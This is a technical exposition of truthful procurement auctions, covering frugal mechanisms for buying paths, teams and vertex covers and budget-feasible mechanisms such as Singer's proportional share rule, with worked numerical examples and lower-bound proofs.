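No truthful auction can guarantee a ratio below 10 on this network. Suppose the single link costs 1 and the 100 links cost nothing, and consider each of the 100 links' cut-offs when the other 99 bid zero. If every cut-off is at least 0.1, the buyer pays at least 10 against a benchmark of 1. If some link has a lower cut-off, suppose instead that its cost is slightly above that cut-off but still below 0.1. The single link now wins with a bid of 1, so it would also win, and be paid at least 1, if its cost were zero. The benchmark would then be the long route's cost, which is below 0.1, so the buyer would pay more than ten times the benchmark.

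For two routes of any lengths s₁ and s₂, Karlin and colleagues proved that no truthful auction has a ratio below √(s₁s₂/2), and they conjectured that this bound can be raised to √(s₁s₂).

### Any network

On a larger network, the buyer first reduces the problem to a contest between two routes:

1. Find the two routes from s to t that share no link and have the lowest total bid, and discard all other links.
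2. Split both routes into segments at the points where they meet.
3. In each segment, buy one side by the square-root rule.

A standard network-flow algorithm finds the pair quickly. Discarding links by their bids does not tempt owners to lie in this case, because when a link in the chosen pair lowers its bid, every pair that contains it becomes cheaper by the same amount, so the buyer keeps the same pair.

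In the network with two bypasses, VCG pays 3 when the links e₁, e₂ and e₃ are free and each bypass costs 1. The only two routes that share no link are e₁ followed by a bypass, and a bypass followed by e₃. In the first step, the buyer discards e₂ because neither route uses it, even though it lies on the cheapest route. The two remaining routes have two links each and tie at a cost of 1, so the buyer pays 1.

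Now suppose each bypass costs 6 and there is also a direct link from s to t that costs 10. The cheapest pair is the free route and the direct link, at a total of 10, against 12 for the two routes that use a bypass. The free route wins, and any one of its owners could ask for up to 10/√3, or about 5.77, and still beat the direct link. But if the owner of e₂ asked for more than 2, the pair's total would exceed 12 and the buyer would keep the two bypass routes instead. The buyer therefore pays 2 for e₂ and 5.77 for each of the other two links, a total of about 13.5, compared with 18 under VCG.

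In a segment with *a* links on one side and *b* on the other, the buyer pays at most √(*ab*) times the cost of the more expensive side. Over all segments, the total is at most the largest √(*ab*) times the cost of the pair, and the pair costs at most 2ν(c). The frugality ratio is therefore at most twice the largest √(*ab*) over all pairs of routes in the network. Karlin and colleagues' lower bound applies to the segment with that largest value when all links outside the pair are prohibitively expensive and the other segments are free. On every network, the mechanism's frugality ratio is thus at most 2√2 times that of the best truthful mechanism. VCG's ratio can exceed the square-root mechanism's by a factor that grows as the square root of the number of links.

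### Hiring several teams

The same idea works for a buyer who needs r teams out of k, where the teams have no members in common. The buyer keeps the r + 1 teams with the lowest total bids, multiplies the total bid of each team with s members by s + λ, and drops the team with the highest result. The buyer chooses λ so that the fractions s/(s + λ) for the r + 1 teams add up to 1.

Suppose the buyer needs two of three bidders: firm A, firm B and a team of ten. Then λ = 5, because 1/6 + 1/6 + 10/15 = 1. The buyer multiplies the bids of A and B by 6 and the team's bid by 15, so each dollar of the team's bid counts 2.5 times as much as a dollar of A's or B's.

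- If only B has a cost, of 1, the buyer hires A and the team. A receives 1, and each team member receives 6/15 = 0.4, for a total of 5. VCG would pay 11.
- If only the team has a cost, of 1 in all, the buyer hires A and B and pays each of them 2.5, again 5 in total. VCG would pay 2.

The benchmark is 2 in both cases, so the ratio is 2.5, which equals λ/r. Karlin and colleagues proved that this mechanism's ratio is at most λ/r, where λ is the largest value given by any r + 1 of the teams, and that no truthful mechanism can achieve a ratio below half that bound. With two teams and r = 1, λ is √(s₁s₂) and the rule is the square-root rule.

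### A general recipe

Chen and colleagues turned these rules into one scheme, the *pruning-lifting mechanism*, which applies to any job:

1. **Prune.** Discard some sellers on the basis of their bids. Raising a bid must never save a seller from removal. A seller who remains must not be able to change who else remains. The remaining sellers must include no monopolist.
2. **Draw the dependency graph.** Represent each remaining seller by a point, and join two points if every remaining feasible set contains at least one of the two sellers.
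3. **Compute weights.** Give each seller a positive weight so that the weights of its neighbours in the graph add up to α times its own weight, with the same α for everyone.
4. **Select.** Divide each bid by the seller's weight and hire the feasible set with the lowest total.
5. **Pay.** Each winner has a highest bid at which it would survive the pruning and a highest bid at which it would win the selection. Pay it the smaller of the two.

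If the graph is connected, step 3 has only one solution, apart from rescaling all the weights. The weights are the coordinates of the *leading eigenvector* of the graph's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each joined pair and a 0 for every other pair. α is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. If the graph has separate pieces, the buyer computes the weights for each piece, and α is the largest of the pieces' eigenvalues.

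These weights balance the worst cases, as the square roots do for two routes. Suppose one remaining seller u has cost 1 and the others have cost 0. Each neighbour v of u can ask for up to v's weight divided by u's weight before the buyer would rather hire u. A seller not joined to u is paid nothing, because the buyer can do without both that seller and u. The payments therefore add up to the total weight of u's neighbours divided by u's own weight, which is α whichever seller u is.

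For two separate routes, every feasible set contains all of P₁ or all of P₂, so the graph joins each link of P₁ to each link of P₂. If each link of P₁ has weight x and each link of P₂ has weight y, step 3 requires s₂y = αx and s₁x = αy. Multiplying the two equations gives α = √(s₁s₂), so x/y = √(s₂/s₁). Dividing the bids by these weights has the same effect as multiplying the total bid of P₁ by √s₁ and that of P₂ by √s₂, which is the square-root rule. In the example with firms A and B and the team of ten, α is 5, which equals λ.

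### The matching lower bound

Chen and colleagues also proved that the balanced payment is unavoidable. Suppose every seller outside the monopoly-free group with the largest α is prohibitively expensive. Then, for any truthful mechanism with a finite frugality ratio, there is a seller in the group and a cost x such that the mechanism pays at least αx when that seller costs x and the others in the group cost nothing.

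The proof compares areas. Suppose two joined sellers u and v have weights w_u and w_v, and the rest of the group is free. In a rectangle of width w_u and height w_v, each point (x, y) represents a cost of x for u and y for v. At every point the buyer must hire u or v. If it hires v, then it would pay v at least y if v were free and u still cost x, so the point lies on or under the curve that shows the payment to a free v as u's cost changes. If it hires u, the point lies on or under the corresponding curve for u. The regions under the two curves therefore cover the rectangle, and their areas add up to at least w_u·w_v.

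The rectangles for all joined pairs have a total area of α/2 times the sum of the squared weights. If the mechanism always paid less than αx, the areas under the curves would add up to less than this total, which is a contradiction.

The argument needs one condition, that the mechanism is *measurable*. Roughly, this means that its payments do not vary so erratically that the areas are undefined. Chen and colleagues consider a mechanism that isn't measurable unlikely to be usable in practice. Karlin and colleagues' proof for hiring several teams loses a factor of 2 because it uses only one point per pair of sellers.

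For two separate routes, the new bound is exactly √(s₁s₂), as Karlin and colleagues had conjectured. The rule for hiring r teams is also the best possible. Gravin credits Yan with an earlier, more complicated proof of the improved bound for a single path.

### Several routes at once

A buyer who needs k routes that share no link keeps the k + 1 such routes with the lowest total bid and then follows the rest of the recipe. Let α be the largest value that any k + 1 such routes in the network can give. Chen and colleagues proved these bounds:

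| Benchmark | Ratio of the mechanism is at most | Ratio of every measurable truthful mechanism is at least |
|---|---|---|
| µ(c), the highest equilibrium total | α/k | α/k |
| ν(c), the lowest equilibrium total | α(k + 1)/k | α/k |

For a single path, the gap against ν(c) is a factor of 2, an improvement on Karlin and colleagues' 2√2. The gap comes from the pruning. In the example with the direct link at 10, the buyer pays about 13.5, which is 1.35 times µ(c) = 10 but 2.3 times ν(c) = 6. The buyer kept the pair of routes with the lowest total, even though one of them is expensive. If it had kept the pair whose costliest route is cheapest, it would have chosen the two bypass routes, which tie at 6, and paid 6.

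If sellers bid honestly, pruning in this way would give the best possible ratio to ν(c). But Chen and colleagues report that the rule is not monotone, so sellers would not bid honestly. They leave open whether some other truthful mechanism closes the gap for k routes.

### Vertex covers

The set of guards at a building's junctions needs no pruning. If the buyer discards one guard, the guard at each neighbouring junction becomes a monopolist, because no one else can watch the corridor between the two junctions. The dependency graph is therefore the building's plan, with junctions as points and corridors as connections.

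Chen and colleagues showed that the mechanism's ratio to ν(c) is at most α. A hired guard's weighted bid cannot exceed the total weighted cost of its unhired neighbours. In the sum of these limits over all hired guards, each unhired guard contributes its cost times the sum of its neighbours' weights, divided by its own weight. This equals α times its cost, so the buyer pays at most α times the total cost of the unhired guards. An earlier result by Elkind and colleagues implies that ν(c) is at least the total cost of the unhired guards.

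The value of α never exceeds Δ, the largest number of corridors at one junction, and it can be much smaller. In the example of the hub with ten corridors, α is √10, and the buyer pays about 3.2 where VCG pays 10. If every junction has the same number of corridors, all the weights are equal and the mechanism is VCG. The earlier auction by Elkind and colleagues guaranteed a ratio of 2Δ and runs quickly, whereas finding the cheapest cover is NP-hard. Chen and colleagues also give a fast version with ratio α, because the proof only requires that the buyer could not save, after weighting, by replacing one hired guard with its unhired neighbours.

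When the plan contains no triangle of corridors, no measurable truthful mechanism has a ratio below α. Triangles raise the benchmark. If one guard in a triangle costs 1 and the other two are free, each of those two can ask for 1, so the benchmark is 2. The mechanism pays 2 and so does not overpay, even though α is 2. On a plan with triangles in some places and none in others, weights that ignore this difference can be far from the best.

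Kempe, Salek and Moore corrected the weights in *Frugal and Truthful Auctions for Vertex Covers, Flows and Cuts*. For each guard, they compute the benchmark when that guard alone costs 1 and the others are free, and divide the guard's row of the adjacency matrix by this number. They then use the leading eigenvector of the new matrix. The ratio, measured against µ(c), is at most the new matrix's largest eigenvalue. They first proved that this ratio is within a factor of 2 of the best possible on every plan. Later, with Chen and colleagues, they used the area argument to remove the factor of 2, which showed that the mechanism is optimal.

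The corrected weights are hard to compute. The number for each guard measures how closely its neighbours are connected to each other, and under a standard assumption no fast algorithm can approximate it well. Kempe, Salek and Moore conjecture that no fast truthful mechanism can stay within a constant factor of the best on all plans. The buyer must therefore choose between a fast mechanism that may be far from the best on some plans and an optimal one that may take too long to run. The two mechanisms are the same on plans without triangles.

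### Cuts and the limits of pruning

Kempe, Salek and Moore treat vertex covers as the basic case and reduce other jobs to them by pruning. One such job is buying a *cut*, a set of links that intersects every route from s to t. An operator might buy one to filter all traffic between the two points. The owner of a direct link from s to t would be a monopolist, since every cut must include that link.

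The buyer first finds the cheapest set of links that includes at least two from every route. It will not buy any link outside this set, so it treats the two ends of each outside link as a single point. Every route then has exactly two links, one from s to some middle point and one from there to t. At each middle point the buyer must buy either all the incoming links or all the outgoing ones, and it uses the square-root rule to choose. If nine links lead into a point and one leads out, the buyer multiplies the total for the nine by 3 before comparing it with the bid for the one.

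The mechanism is within a factor of 2 of the best truthful mechanism when measured against µ(c). The area argument improved this from the original factor of 4. Kempe, Salek and Moore conjecture that the mechanism is optimal. The remaining factor of 2 arises because pruning removes competition, which can double the benchmark.

For some jobs no pruning of this kind is possible, and for others it raises the benchmark too much. Chen and colleagues expect their scheme to do poorly when the dependency graph has few connections, because the scheme's weights depend on pairs of sellers of whom the buyer must hire at least one. Some jobs have few such pairs even when competition is weak. All the known lower bounds also rely on these pairs, so it is still unknown which jobs allow a mechanism close to the best.

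### Since 2010

Research on frugal mechanisms has been fairly quiet since these two papers, while the literature on fixed budgets has become busier. *Multidimensional Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design* (2025), which is part of that literature, cites the frugality papers of 2003 to 2010 and one later extension to vertex covers and knapsack problems. Other recent work changes the assumptions.

In *Mechanism Design with Predictions*, Xu and Lu (2022) let the buyer choose the weights using predicted costs, such as those based on past bids. The buyer also picks a number γ of at least 1, where a larger γ tolerates more prediction error. With exact predictions, the auction pays at most 2γ times the cost of the second-cheapest path. With arbitrarily bad predictions, it can pay up to n²/γ times that cost, where n is the number of links. With 100 links and γ = 5, these limits are 10 and 2,000 times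 that cost, while VCG always pays less than 100 times. The auction remains truthful even when the predictions are wrong, but the buyer risks overpaying by more than under VCG.

*Willy Wonka Mechanisms* (2024) relaxes the honesty requirement so that a lie may sometimes be profitable, but may not improve a seller's best case or worst case. The paper's procurement auction never pays more than twice the cost of the second-best solution, as long as each seller could also win as part of a larger group. This limit does not grow with team size, but it holds only if sellers overlook the less obvious lies, and a well-informed seller might notice them.

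### The price of the handicap

The handicap can make the buyer choose a more expensive team. If one route has 100 links and the other has one, the buyer takes the single link even if it costs almost ten times as much as the long route. For any two separate routes, the winner can cost up to √(s₂/s₁) times as much as the cheaper route, where s₁ and s₂ are the numbers of links in the shorter and longer routes.

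No such limit holds on larger networks, because the pruning can discard a link that the cheapest route needs. In the first bypass example, the buyer discards e₂ and uses a route that costs 1, although a free one exists. A public buyer who cares more about total costs than payments may therefore prefer VCG.

Weighting the bids reduces the gain from false names but does not remove it. Suppose the owner of a free link, whose rival costs 1, can pass it off as 100 links. The square-root mechanism then pays the owner 10, compared with 100 under VCG and 1 if the owner is honest.

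The ratio also grows with the size of the teams. It is still 100 when a team of 10,000 competes against a single rival. When both routes have 100 links, the weights are equal and the ratio is 100, as under VCG.

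## Spending within a fixed budget: the proportional share rule

Weighting the bids can lower the total payment for a complete route, but that payment can still grow with the number of sellers hired. A buyer whose purchases are useful separately can instead set a budget and buy as much as it allows. *Budget Feasible Mechanisms* (Singer, 2010) posed this problem. Each seller offers one item and has a private cost, while the buyer's budget B and the value of the items are public. A mechanism is *budget-feasible* if it is truthful and the total payments, not only the total costs, are at most B for any seller costs.

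A mechanism is compared with a buyer who knows every seller's cost and pays each seller exactly that. Its *approximation factor* is the largest ratio, over all possible costs, of the value this informed buyer could get to the value the mechanism obtains. A mechanism with a factor of 2 therefore always obtains at least half of the best value.

### Payments that depend on the rule

In the auctions discussed so far, a designer could choose any monotone selection rule and then work out the threshold payments. With a fixed budget, the designer must choose a rule whose threshold payments total no more than the budget. The buyer pays each winner the most that seller could have bid and still won, so whether the buyer can afford a set of sellers depends on the selection rule as well as the bids.

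VCG can exceed the budget because it picks the most valuable set whose costs fit within the budget, then pays each winner its threshold, which can be far above its cost. In Singer's example, n sellers have items of equal value, one seller's cost equals the budget, and the others have tiny costs. VCG buys the n − 1 cheap items. Each cheap seller could have bid almost the whole budget and still won, so the buyer pays about n − 1 times the budget. If the budget is 100 and there are ten cheap sellers with a cost of 1 each, each could have bid 91 and still won, so the buyer owes 910.

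Cancelling the purchase whenever the total is too high does not help, because sellers could then gain by lying, as in the example with three television stations.

### Items of equal value

Singer's *proportional share rule* gives each winner an equal claim on the budget. Sort the sellers so that c₁ ≤ c₂ ≤ … and find the largest k for which

c_k ≤ B/k.

The buyer buys the k cheapest items and pays each winner the smaller of B/k and c_(k+1), the lowest losing bid. If every seller wins, each receives B/k. The total payment cannot exceed k · B/k = B.

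With a budget of 100 and six sellers, the rule works as follows.

| k | Cost of the k-th seller | Equal share 100/k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 50 |
| 3 | 20 | 33.33 |
| 4 | 24 | 25 |
| 5 | 30 | 20 |
| 6 | 40 | 16.67 |

The fourth seller's cost is within its share and the fifth seller's is not, so the buyer buys four items and pays 25 for each.

A buyer who knew the costs could afford five items, at a total cost of 89. But a buyer who used that selection rule, breaking ties in favor of the set with the lower total cost, would have to pay thresholds of 30, 30, 31, 35 and 40, or 166 in all. The seller with a cost of 30, for example, could ask for up to 40 before the sixth seller replaced it. The seller with a cost of 24 could ask for up to 35, because the other four winners cost 65 together, which leaves 35 of the budget.

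The proportional share rule is truthful because it pays each winner exactly its threshold. If a winner raises its bid while the others keep theirs, no group of more than k sellers will meet the condition, because none met it before and a higher bid cannot help.

- If the new bid is at most B/k and at most c_(k+1), the same k sellers are still the cheapest and still meet the condition, so the seller wins.
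- If the new bid is above c_(k+1), the seller is no longer among the k cheapest. It could win only in a larger group, and none qualifies.
- If the new bid is above B/k but not above c_(k+1), the seller is now the most expensive of the k. The group of k fails, and the buyer takes a smaller group without it.

The limit c_(k+1) matters when the first losing seller's cost is below an equal share of the budget. Suppose the costs are 5, 10, 20, 22 and 24, and an equal share among four winners is 25. The first four sellers win, and each receives 24. If the buyer paid them 25 instead, the seller with a cost of 24 could bid 21, displace the seller with a cost of 22 and make a profit of 1.

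Anari, Goel and Nikzad (2014), in *Mechanism Design for Crowdsourcing*, describe this rule as a descending clock auction. The buyer offers every seller the same price and lowers it until the budget covers everyone who remains. In the first example, the sixth seller leaves at 40 and the fifth at 30, and the clock stops at 25, when the budget covers the other four. In the second example, the budget still cannot cover five sellers at 25. The clock stops at 24, when the fifth leaves and the budget covers the other four.

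### Half the best value

The rule buys at least half as many items as a buyer who knew the sellers' costs could afford. Suppose that buyer could afford ℓ items, and let m be half of ℓ, rounded up. The costs of the ℓ cheapest sellers add up to at most B. At least m of these sellers, including the m-th, have a cost of c_m or more, so c_m is at most B/m. The m-th seller therefore meets the rule's condition, and the buyer gets at least m items.

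No deterministic mechanism can guarantee more than half of what a buyer who knew the sellers' costs could get. Suppose the budget is 100 and two sellers each have a cost of 51. The buyer can afford only one item, and a mechanism that bought neither would have no finite approximation factor, so suppose it buys from the first seller. If that seller's cost were 1 instead, it would still win and would still be paid at least 51. The remaining 49 would not cover the second seller's cost, so the buyer would get one item, although a buyer who knew the costs could have bought both for 52.

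The rule also buys at least as many items as any other budget-feasible mechanism that meets two conditions. Singer assumes that the mechanism ignores the sellers' identities and that a winner who lowers its bid never makes another winner lose. Suppose such a mechanism has s winners, one of whom has a cost above B/s. If the other winners lower their bids to the lowest winning bid, and this seller then does the same, all s sellers still win. This seller's threshold is above B/s, because it also won with its original bid after the others had lowered theirs. All s bids are now equal, so every winner has the same threshold, and the payments exceed the budget. Every winner's cost must therefore be at most B/s, which means that s cannot exceed k.

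### Items of different value

Now let seller i's item have a known value v_i, and let the value of a set be the sum of its items' values. The buyer sorts the sellers by cost per unit of value and takes the largest k for which

c_k / v_k ≤ B / (v₁ + … + v_k).

Each winner receives the same price per unit of value, which is the smaller of B/(v₁ + … + v_k) and the first loser's cost per unit of value. The table shows an example with a budget of 100.

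| Seller | Value | Cost | Cost per unit of value | Budget per unit of value so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | 15 | 1.5 | 10 |
| X | 6 | 18 | 3 | 6.25 |
| Y | 4 | 16 | 4 | 5 |
| Z | 5 | 26 | 5.2 | 4 |

The buyer takes W, X and Y at 5 per unit and pays them 50, 30 and 20. It gets a value of 20, while an informed buyer could have bought all four items, worth 25, for 75.

By itself, this rule can fail badly when one item is worth much more than the rest. Suppose the budget is 100, and one seller has an item of value 100 and cost 100, while another has an item of value 1 and cost 0.5. The small item comes first in the order because it costs less per unit of value. The large item costs 1 per unit of value, slightly more than the limit of 100/101, so the buyer gets a value of 1 instead of 100.

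The loss can never exceed a certain amount, however. Let V be the value of the winners and v* the highest value of any single item. The first loser costs more than B/(V + v_(k+1)) per unit of value, and all later sellers cost at least as much per unit. An informed buyer who spent the whole budget on these sellers would therefore get less than V + v_(k+1) from them. Adding the winners' own value gives

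best value < 2V + v*.

Chen, Gravin and Lu (2010), in *On the Approximability of Budget Feasible Mechanisms*, turned this into a randomized mechanism. With probability 1/3 the buyer offers the whole budget for the most valuable item, worth v*, and with probability 2/3 it uses the proportional share rule, which obtains value V. The expected value is (v* + 2V)/3, more than a third of the best value the budget could buy. Since each of the two rules is truthful, no seller can gain by lying even if it learns in advance which one the buyer will use.

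A buyer who wants to avoid randomizing cannot simply take the better of the two options, because the payments may exceed the budget. Suppose the budget is 100, one seller has value 3 and cost 30, and another has value 2 and cost 10. The pair is worth 5, so the buyer would choose it. But if the first seller raised its bid until it dropped out of the pair, the buyer would buy from it alone, at any price up to 100. Its threshold is therefore 100, the second seller's is 40, and the buyer owes 140.

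Chen and colleagues avoid this by leaving out the most valuable seller when calculating the best value the buyer could get if it could also buy fractions of items. If this value is at most 1 + √2 times v*, the buyer buys only the most valuable item and pays B for it. Otherwise it applies the proportional share rule to all sellers, including the most valuable one. The most valuable seller's bid therefore no longer affects which option the buyer chooses. The factor is 2 + √2, or about 3.41, compared with 5 for Singer's mechanism for such items.

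### Splitting the budget more carefully

In the example with W, X, Y and Z, Chen and colleagues' deterministic mechanism buys only W and pays 100 for it, because the other three items are together worth 15, less than 2.41 times W's value of 10. *Optimal Budget-Feasible Mechanisms for Additive Valuations* (Gravin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) lowered the factor to 3 with a mechanism that can divide the budget between the most valuable seller and the rest.

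In the first stage, the buyer gradually lowers a price per unit of value and discards sellers whose cost per unit is higher. The buyer stops when the budget would cover all remaining sellers at that price except the most valuable one, called M. In the example, the price starts at 100/10 = 10 and stops at 100/15, or about 6.67, with all four sellers remaining. As in the pruning step of the frugal mechanisms, a seller who remains cannot change who else remains. The stopping price also caps what any seller can receive per unit of value.

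In the second stage, the buyer compares M's value v_M with the total value v_T of the others.

1. If v_M is at most half of v_T, the buyer takes all the others at the stopping price.
2. If v_M is at least twice v_T, the buyer takes only M, again at the stopping price.
3. Otherwise, the buyer offers M the fraction (2v_M − v_T)/(v_M + v_T) of the budget, or the capped price if that is lower. If M accepts, the buyer offers the rest of the budget to the others in proportion to their values, and each may accept or refuse. If M refuses, the buyer takes all the others at the stopping price.

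In the example, M is W, and the offer to W is (20 − 15)/25 of the budget, or 20. W accepts, since its cost is 15. The remaining 80 is split into offers of 32 to X, 21.33 to Y and 26.67 to Z, which all three accept. The buyer gets all four items, as an informed buyer would.

The fraction in the third case is set so that the buyer gets at least a third of the best value whether M accepts or refuses. Let v = v_M + v_T. When the clock stops, the budget does not cover all the remaining sellers at the stopping price p, so B/p is less than v. Every discarded item costs at least p per unit of value, so an informed buyer gets at most v plus (B minus the remaining sellers' costs)/p, which is less than 2v. In the first two cases, the buyer gets at least two thirds of v, and so more than a third of the best value. If M refuses its offer, its cost is higher than the offer, so the informed buyer has less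 money left for other items. The bound then falls from 2v to 2v − (2v_M − v_T) = 3v_T, which is three times what the buyer gets. A similar calculation covers the case in which M accepts.

Gravin and colleagues also give a randomized mechanism with a factor of 2. After the same first stage, the buyer draws M's offer at random and divides the rest of the budget among the others in proportion to value. In the example, the buyer offers W nothing half the time and otherwise an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 66.67. The expected value is about 15.9, below the 25 that the deterministic mechanism achieves at these costs. Randomizing improves the worst-case guarantee but may give the buyer less value at other costs.

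### What no mechanism can guarantee

Chen and colleagues proved that a factor of 2 is the best possible, even with randomization. Take two items of equal value whose costs add up to the budget of 100, split as 1 and 99, 2 and 98, and so on up to 99 and 1. A deterministic budget-feasible mechanism can buy both items at no more than one of these 99 splits. Suppose it bought both at 30 and 70 and also at 60 and 40. Both sellers would then win at costs of 30 and 40, with thresholds of at least 60 and 70, which add up to more than the budget. A randomized mechanism picks one such rule at random, so at some split it buys both items with a probability of at most 1/99. A buyer who knew the costs would always get both, so the factor approaches 2 as the splits become finer.

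For deterministic mechanisms, Chen and colleagues proved a higher limit of 1 + √2, about 2.41. They use an item M of value √2, two items P and Q of value 1 each, and a budget of 100, and suppose that some deterministic mechanism has a factor below 1 + √2. If the budget covers the costs of all three items together, the mechanism must buy at least two, because M alone is worth exactly 1/(1 + √2) of the total value. If the best affordable set is M with one other item, the mechanism cannot buy only P or only Q. The rest of the proof has three steps.

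1. Let Q cost 70 and P cost some amount c below 30. M's threshold cannot be 100 − c or more throughout any range of values of c. If it were, give M a cost so low that all three items are affordable. M would win and receive at least 100 − c, leaving at most c. Since that is too little for Q, the buyer would have to take P for exactly c. But P would also win with a slightly higher cost in the same range, so its threshold must be above c, which is a contradiction.
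2. There is therefore a c at which M's threshold is below 100 − c. By symmetry, there is a d slightly above c such that M's threshold is below 100 − d when P costs 70 and Q costs d. Let M cost just under 100 − d, which is above both thresholds if d is close enough to c. When P costs c and Q costs 70, M loses, although M and P are affordable together. The mechanism must then buy both P and Q. When P costs 70 and Q costs d, it must again buy both.
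3. Finally, let P cost c and Q cost d. Q would win with a bid of 70 against these rivals, and so would P. Both win, each receives at least 70, and the buyer has spent 140.

Nobody appears to have closed the gap between 2.41 and 3. *From Welfare to Utility* (Eden, Goldner and colleagues, 2026) listed these as the best known bounds in August 2026, and *Repeated Descent* (Charalampopoulos, Fotakis and Tolias, 2026) gives the same figures. Gravin and colleagues explain that their method cannot improve on 3 because they compare their mechanism with an informed buyer who can also buy fractions of items, and no deterministic mechanism can achieve a better factor against that buyer. Suppose three items of equal value each cost slightly more than half the budget, so a deterministic mechanism can buy only one. If the cost to the seller of that item falls to zero, the mechanism still buys only that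 item, while the informed buyer gets it for nothing and spends the whole budget on almost two more. A better factor would need a mechanism designed for indivisible items.

A weaker honesty requirement does allow a better factor. *Breaking Barriers, Finding Boundaries*, by De Keijzer, Schäfer and colleagues, uses the condition behind the Willy Wonka mechanisms, which rules out only the more obvious profitable lies. It gives a deterministic mechanism with a factor of 2 and proves that no deterministic mechanism can do better under this condition. A randomized mechanism can give the buyer, in expectation, as much value as an informed buyer would get, provided the underlying selection problem can be solved exactly.

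### Many small sellers

The impossibility proofs above use two or three sellers who each need a large part of the budget. But on a crowdsourcing platform such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a buyer may hire hundreds of people for small tasks. So Anari and colleagues studied *large markets*, in which every seller's cost is tiny compared with the budget.

The proportional share rule can get the buyer only half the value that a buyer who knew the sellers' costs would get. Suppose the budget is 100 and all items have equal value, with 100 sellers who have a cost of 0 and another 100 who have a cost of 1. The 101st seller's cost of 1 is above its share of the budget, 100/101, so the buyer gets 100 items and pays 1 for each. A buyer who knew the costs could get all 200 items for the same 100. The rule falls short here because it sets a single cut-off, so the buyer has to pay the zero-cost sellers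 as much as it would need to offer the others.

Anari and colleagues replace the cut-off with a gradual one. They first assume that the buyer can purchase part of an item, such as some of a worker's time. From a seller with cost x per unit of value, the buyer takes the fraction

f(x/r) = ln(e − x/r),

which falls from 1 at a cost of zero to 0 at a cost of (e − 1)r. The seller receives its cost for that fraction plus the area under the curve to the right of its cost, which makes honesty its best strategy as long as its own bid does not affect r. The buyer wants the largest r that the budget allows. To keep a seller's bid out of the calculation, it works out r for each seller as if that seller's cost were zero. This lowers r slightly, but in a large market the effect is negligible.

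In the example, r is about 0.71. The buyer takes the free items whole and pays about 0.71 for each. It pays each of the other sellers 0.29 for about 26 percent of an item. The total value is about 126, compared with 100 under the proportional share rule. This is 63 percent of the best value, a factor of e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58, which the mechanism guarantees in every large market. If the buyer cannot divide the items, it can buy whole ones at random with matching probabilities. In smaller markets with items of equal value, Anari and colleagues' bound gives a factor of about 1.69 if no seller's cost exceeds a twentieth of the budget, and 1.63 if none exceeds a fortieth.

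They also prove that no truthful mechanism can do better in large markets, even one that is randomized and only has to stay within budget on average. In their hard case, each seller's cost is random. It is zero with probability 1/e, and at most x with probability 1/(e(1 − x)) for x up to 1 − 1/e. They show that a buyer who doesn't know the individual costs can do no better than offer everyone the same price. To hire more sellers, the buyer must raise the price for all of them, and with this distribution each additional seller adds exactly 1 to the total bill. The average cost is 0.264. With 1,000 sellers and a budget of 264, a buyer who knew every cost could expect to hire nearly everyone, but the best single price is 0.418, which about 632 sellers accept.

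### Money left over

All of these mechanisms treat unspent money as worthless, and the proportional share rule often spends the whole budget. Eden and colleagues object that many buyers could use the remainder elsewhere, so it may be better to maximize value minus payments. But without some knowledge of the likely costs, no mechanism can guarantee any fraction of the best possible value minus payments. If a single seller has an item worth 10 to the buyer, any offer below 10 may fall slightly short of the seller's cost, in which case no sale takes place. An offer of 10 leaves the buyer with no gain even if the seller accepts.

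Social welfare, the value of the items minus the sellers' costs, is easier. Eden and colleagues adapt Chen and colleagues' approach and get the same factor of 2 + √2 for a buyer with a fixed budget. The result also holds if the buyer gives the sellers' costs more or less weight, for example because those costs include environmental damage.

### Workers who arrive one at a time

On a real platform, the buyer usually cannot collect all the bids before choosing. In *Pricing mechanisms for crowdsourcing markets* (2013), Singer and Mittal designed truthful mechanisms for requesters on sites like Mechanical Turk, who have a budget and a deadline and deal with workers as they arrive. They proved that these mechanisms achieve results within a constant factor of the best possible. They noted that most platforms gave requesters no suitable pricing tools.

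The proportional share idea also works with take-it-or-leave-it offers. If a buyer with budget B expects a total value of t, it can offer each new worker B/t per unit of value. Charalampopoulos and colleagues explain that a guess for t far below the best attainable value makes the offers too high, while a guess far above it makes them too low for the buyer to collect much value. Their mechanism starts with the highest sensible guess and halves it until the purchases reach a set value, then returns to the highest guess and repeats. It sets the offers so that the buyer runs out of workers before it runs out of money.

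If the workers arrive in random order, the proven factor is 1,046, even when items overlap in value. This is at least 200 times better than the previous result for such offers, but it guarantees the buyer less than a thousandth of the best value. A buyer who can collect all the bids first is guaranteed a third when values add up.

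## Budgets when items overlap in value

The proportional share rule gives each winner a part of the budget in proportion to the value of its item. This works when every item has a fixed value, but the values of many purchases overlap. An advertiser who buys radio time and website space reaches fewer people than the sum of the two audiences, because some people use both. Similarly, a second dataset much like the first adds little. *Budget-Feasible Mechanisms for Submodular Welfare Maximization in Procurement Auctions* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists buying data for AI among the uses of budget-feasible mechanisms, along with crowdsourcing, industrial purchasing and paying people to spread a message through their social networks.

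A buyer's value v(S) for a set S of items is *submodular* if each item adds less, or at least no more, the more the buyer already has. If T contains all of S, and item i is in neither set, then

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T).

Each side of the inequality is a *marginal value*, the amount that i adds to the value of a set. The standard example is *coverage*, where the value of a set of channels is the number of people reached by at least one of them. Singer used coverage to model an advertising campaign with a fixed budget.

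Suppose the budget is 100 and the advertiser can choose among three channels.

| Channel | Audience in thousands | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Radio station | 50 | 10 |
| Magazine | 50, none of them radio listeners | 50 |
| Website | 30, of whom 10 are radio listeners and 20 read the magazine | 25 |

### How a higher bid can earn a larger share

The natural extension of the proportional share rule is *greedy*. At each step the buyer turns to the seller with the highest marginal value per unit of cost. It accepts seller i if

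c_i ≤ B · m_i / V,

where m_i is the value that i adds at that moment and V is the total value including i. It stops at the first seller who fails this test.

The radio station comes first, with 5 thousand people per unit of cost. The website would now add only 20 thousand people, or 0.8 thousand per unit, so the magazine comes next with 1 thousand per unit. Its cost of 50 equals its share, 100 · 50/100. The website then adds nobody, and the buyer reaches 100 thousand people through the radio station and the magazine.

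If the buyer paid each winner its share, both would receive 50, and the radio station could do better by bidding 55 instead of 10. The website would then come first, with 1.2 per unit, and the station second, adding 40 thousand people. The magazine would add 30 thousand, but its share would be 30, less than its cost, so it would lose. The station's share would be 100 · 40/70, or about 57. The station adds fewer people when it comes second, but its share rises because the magazine no longer wins.

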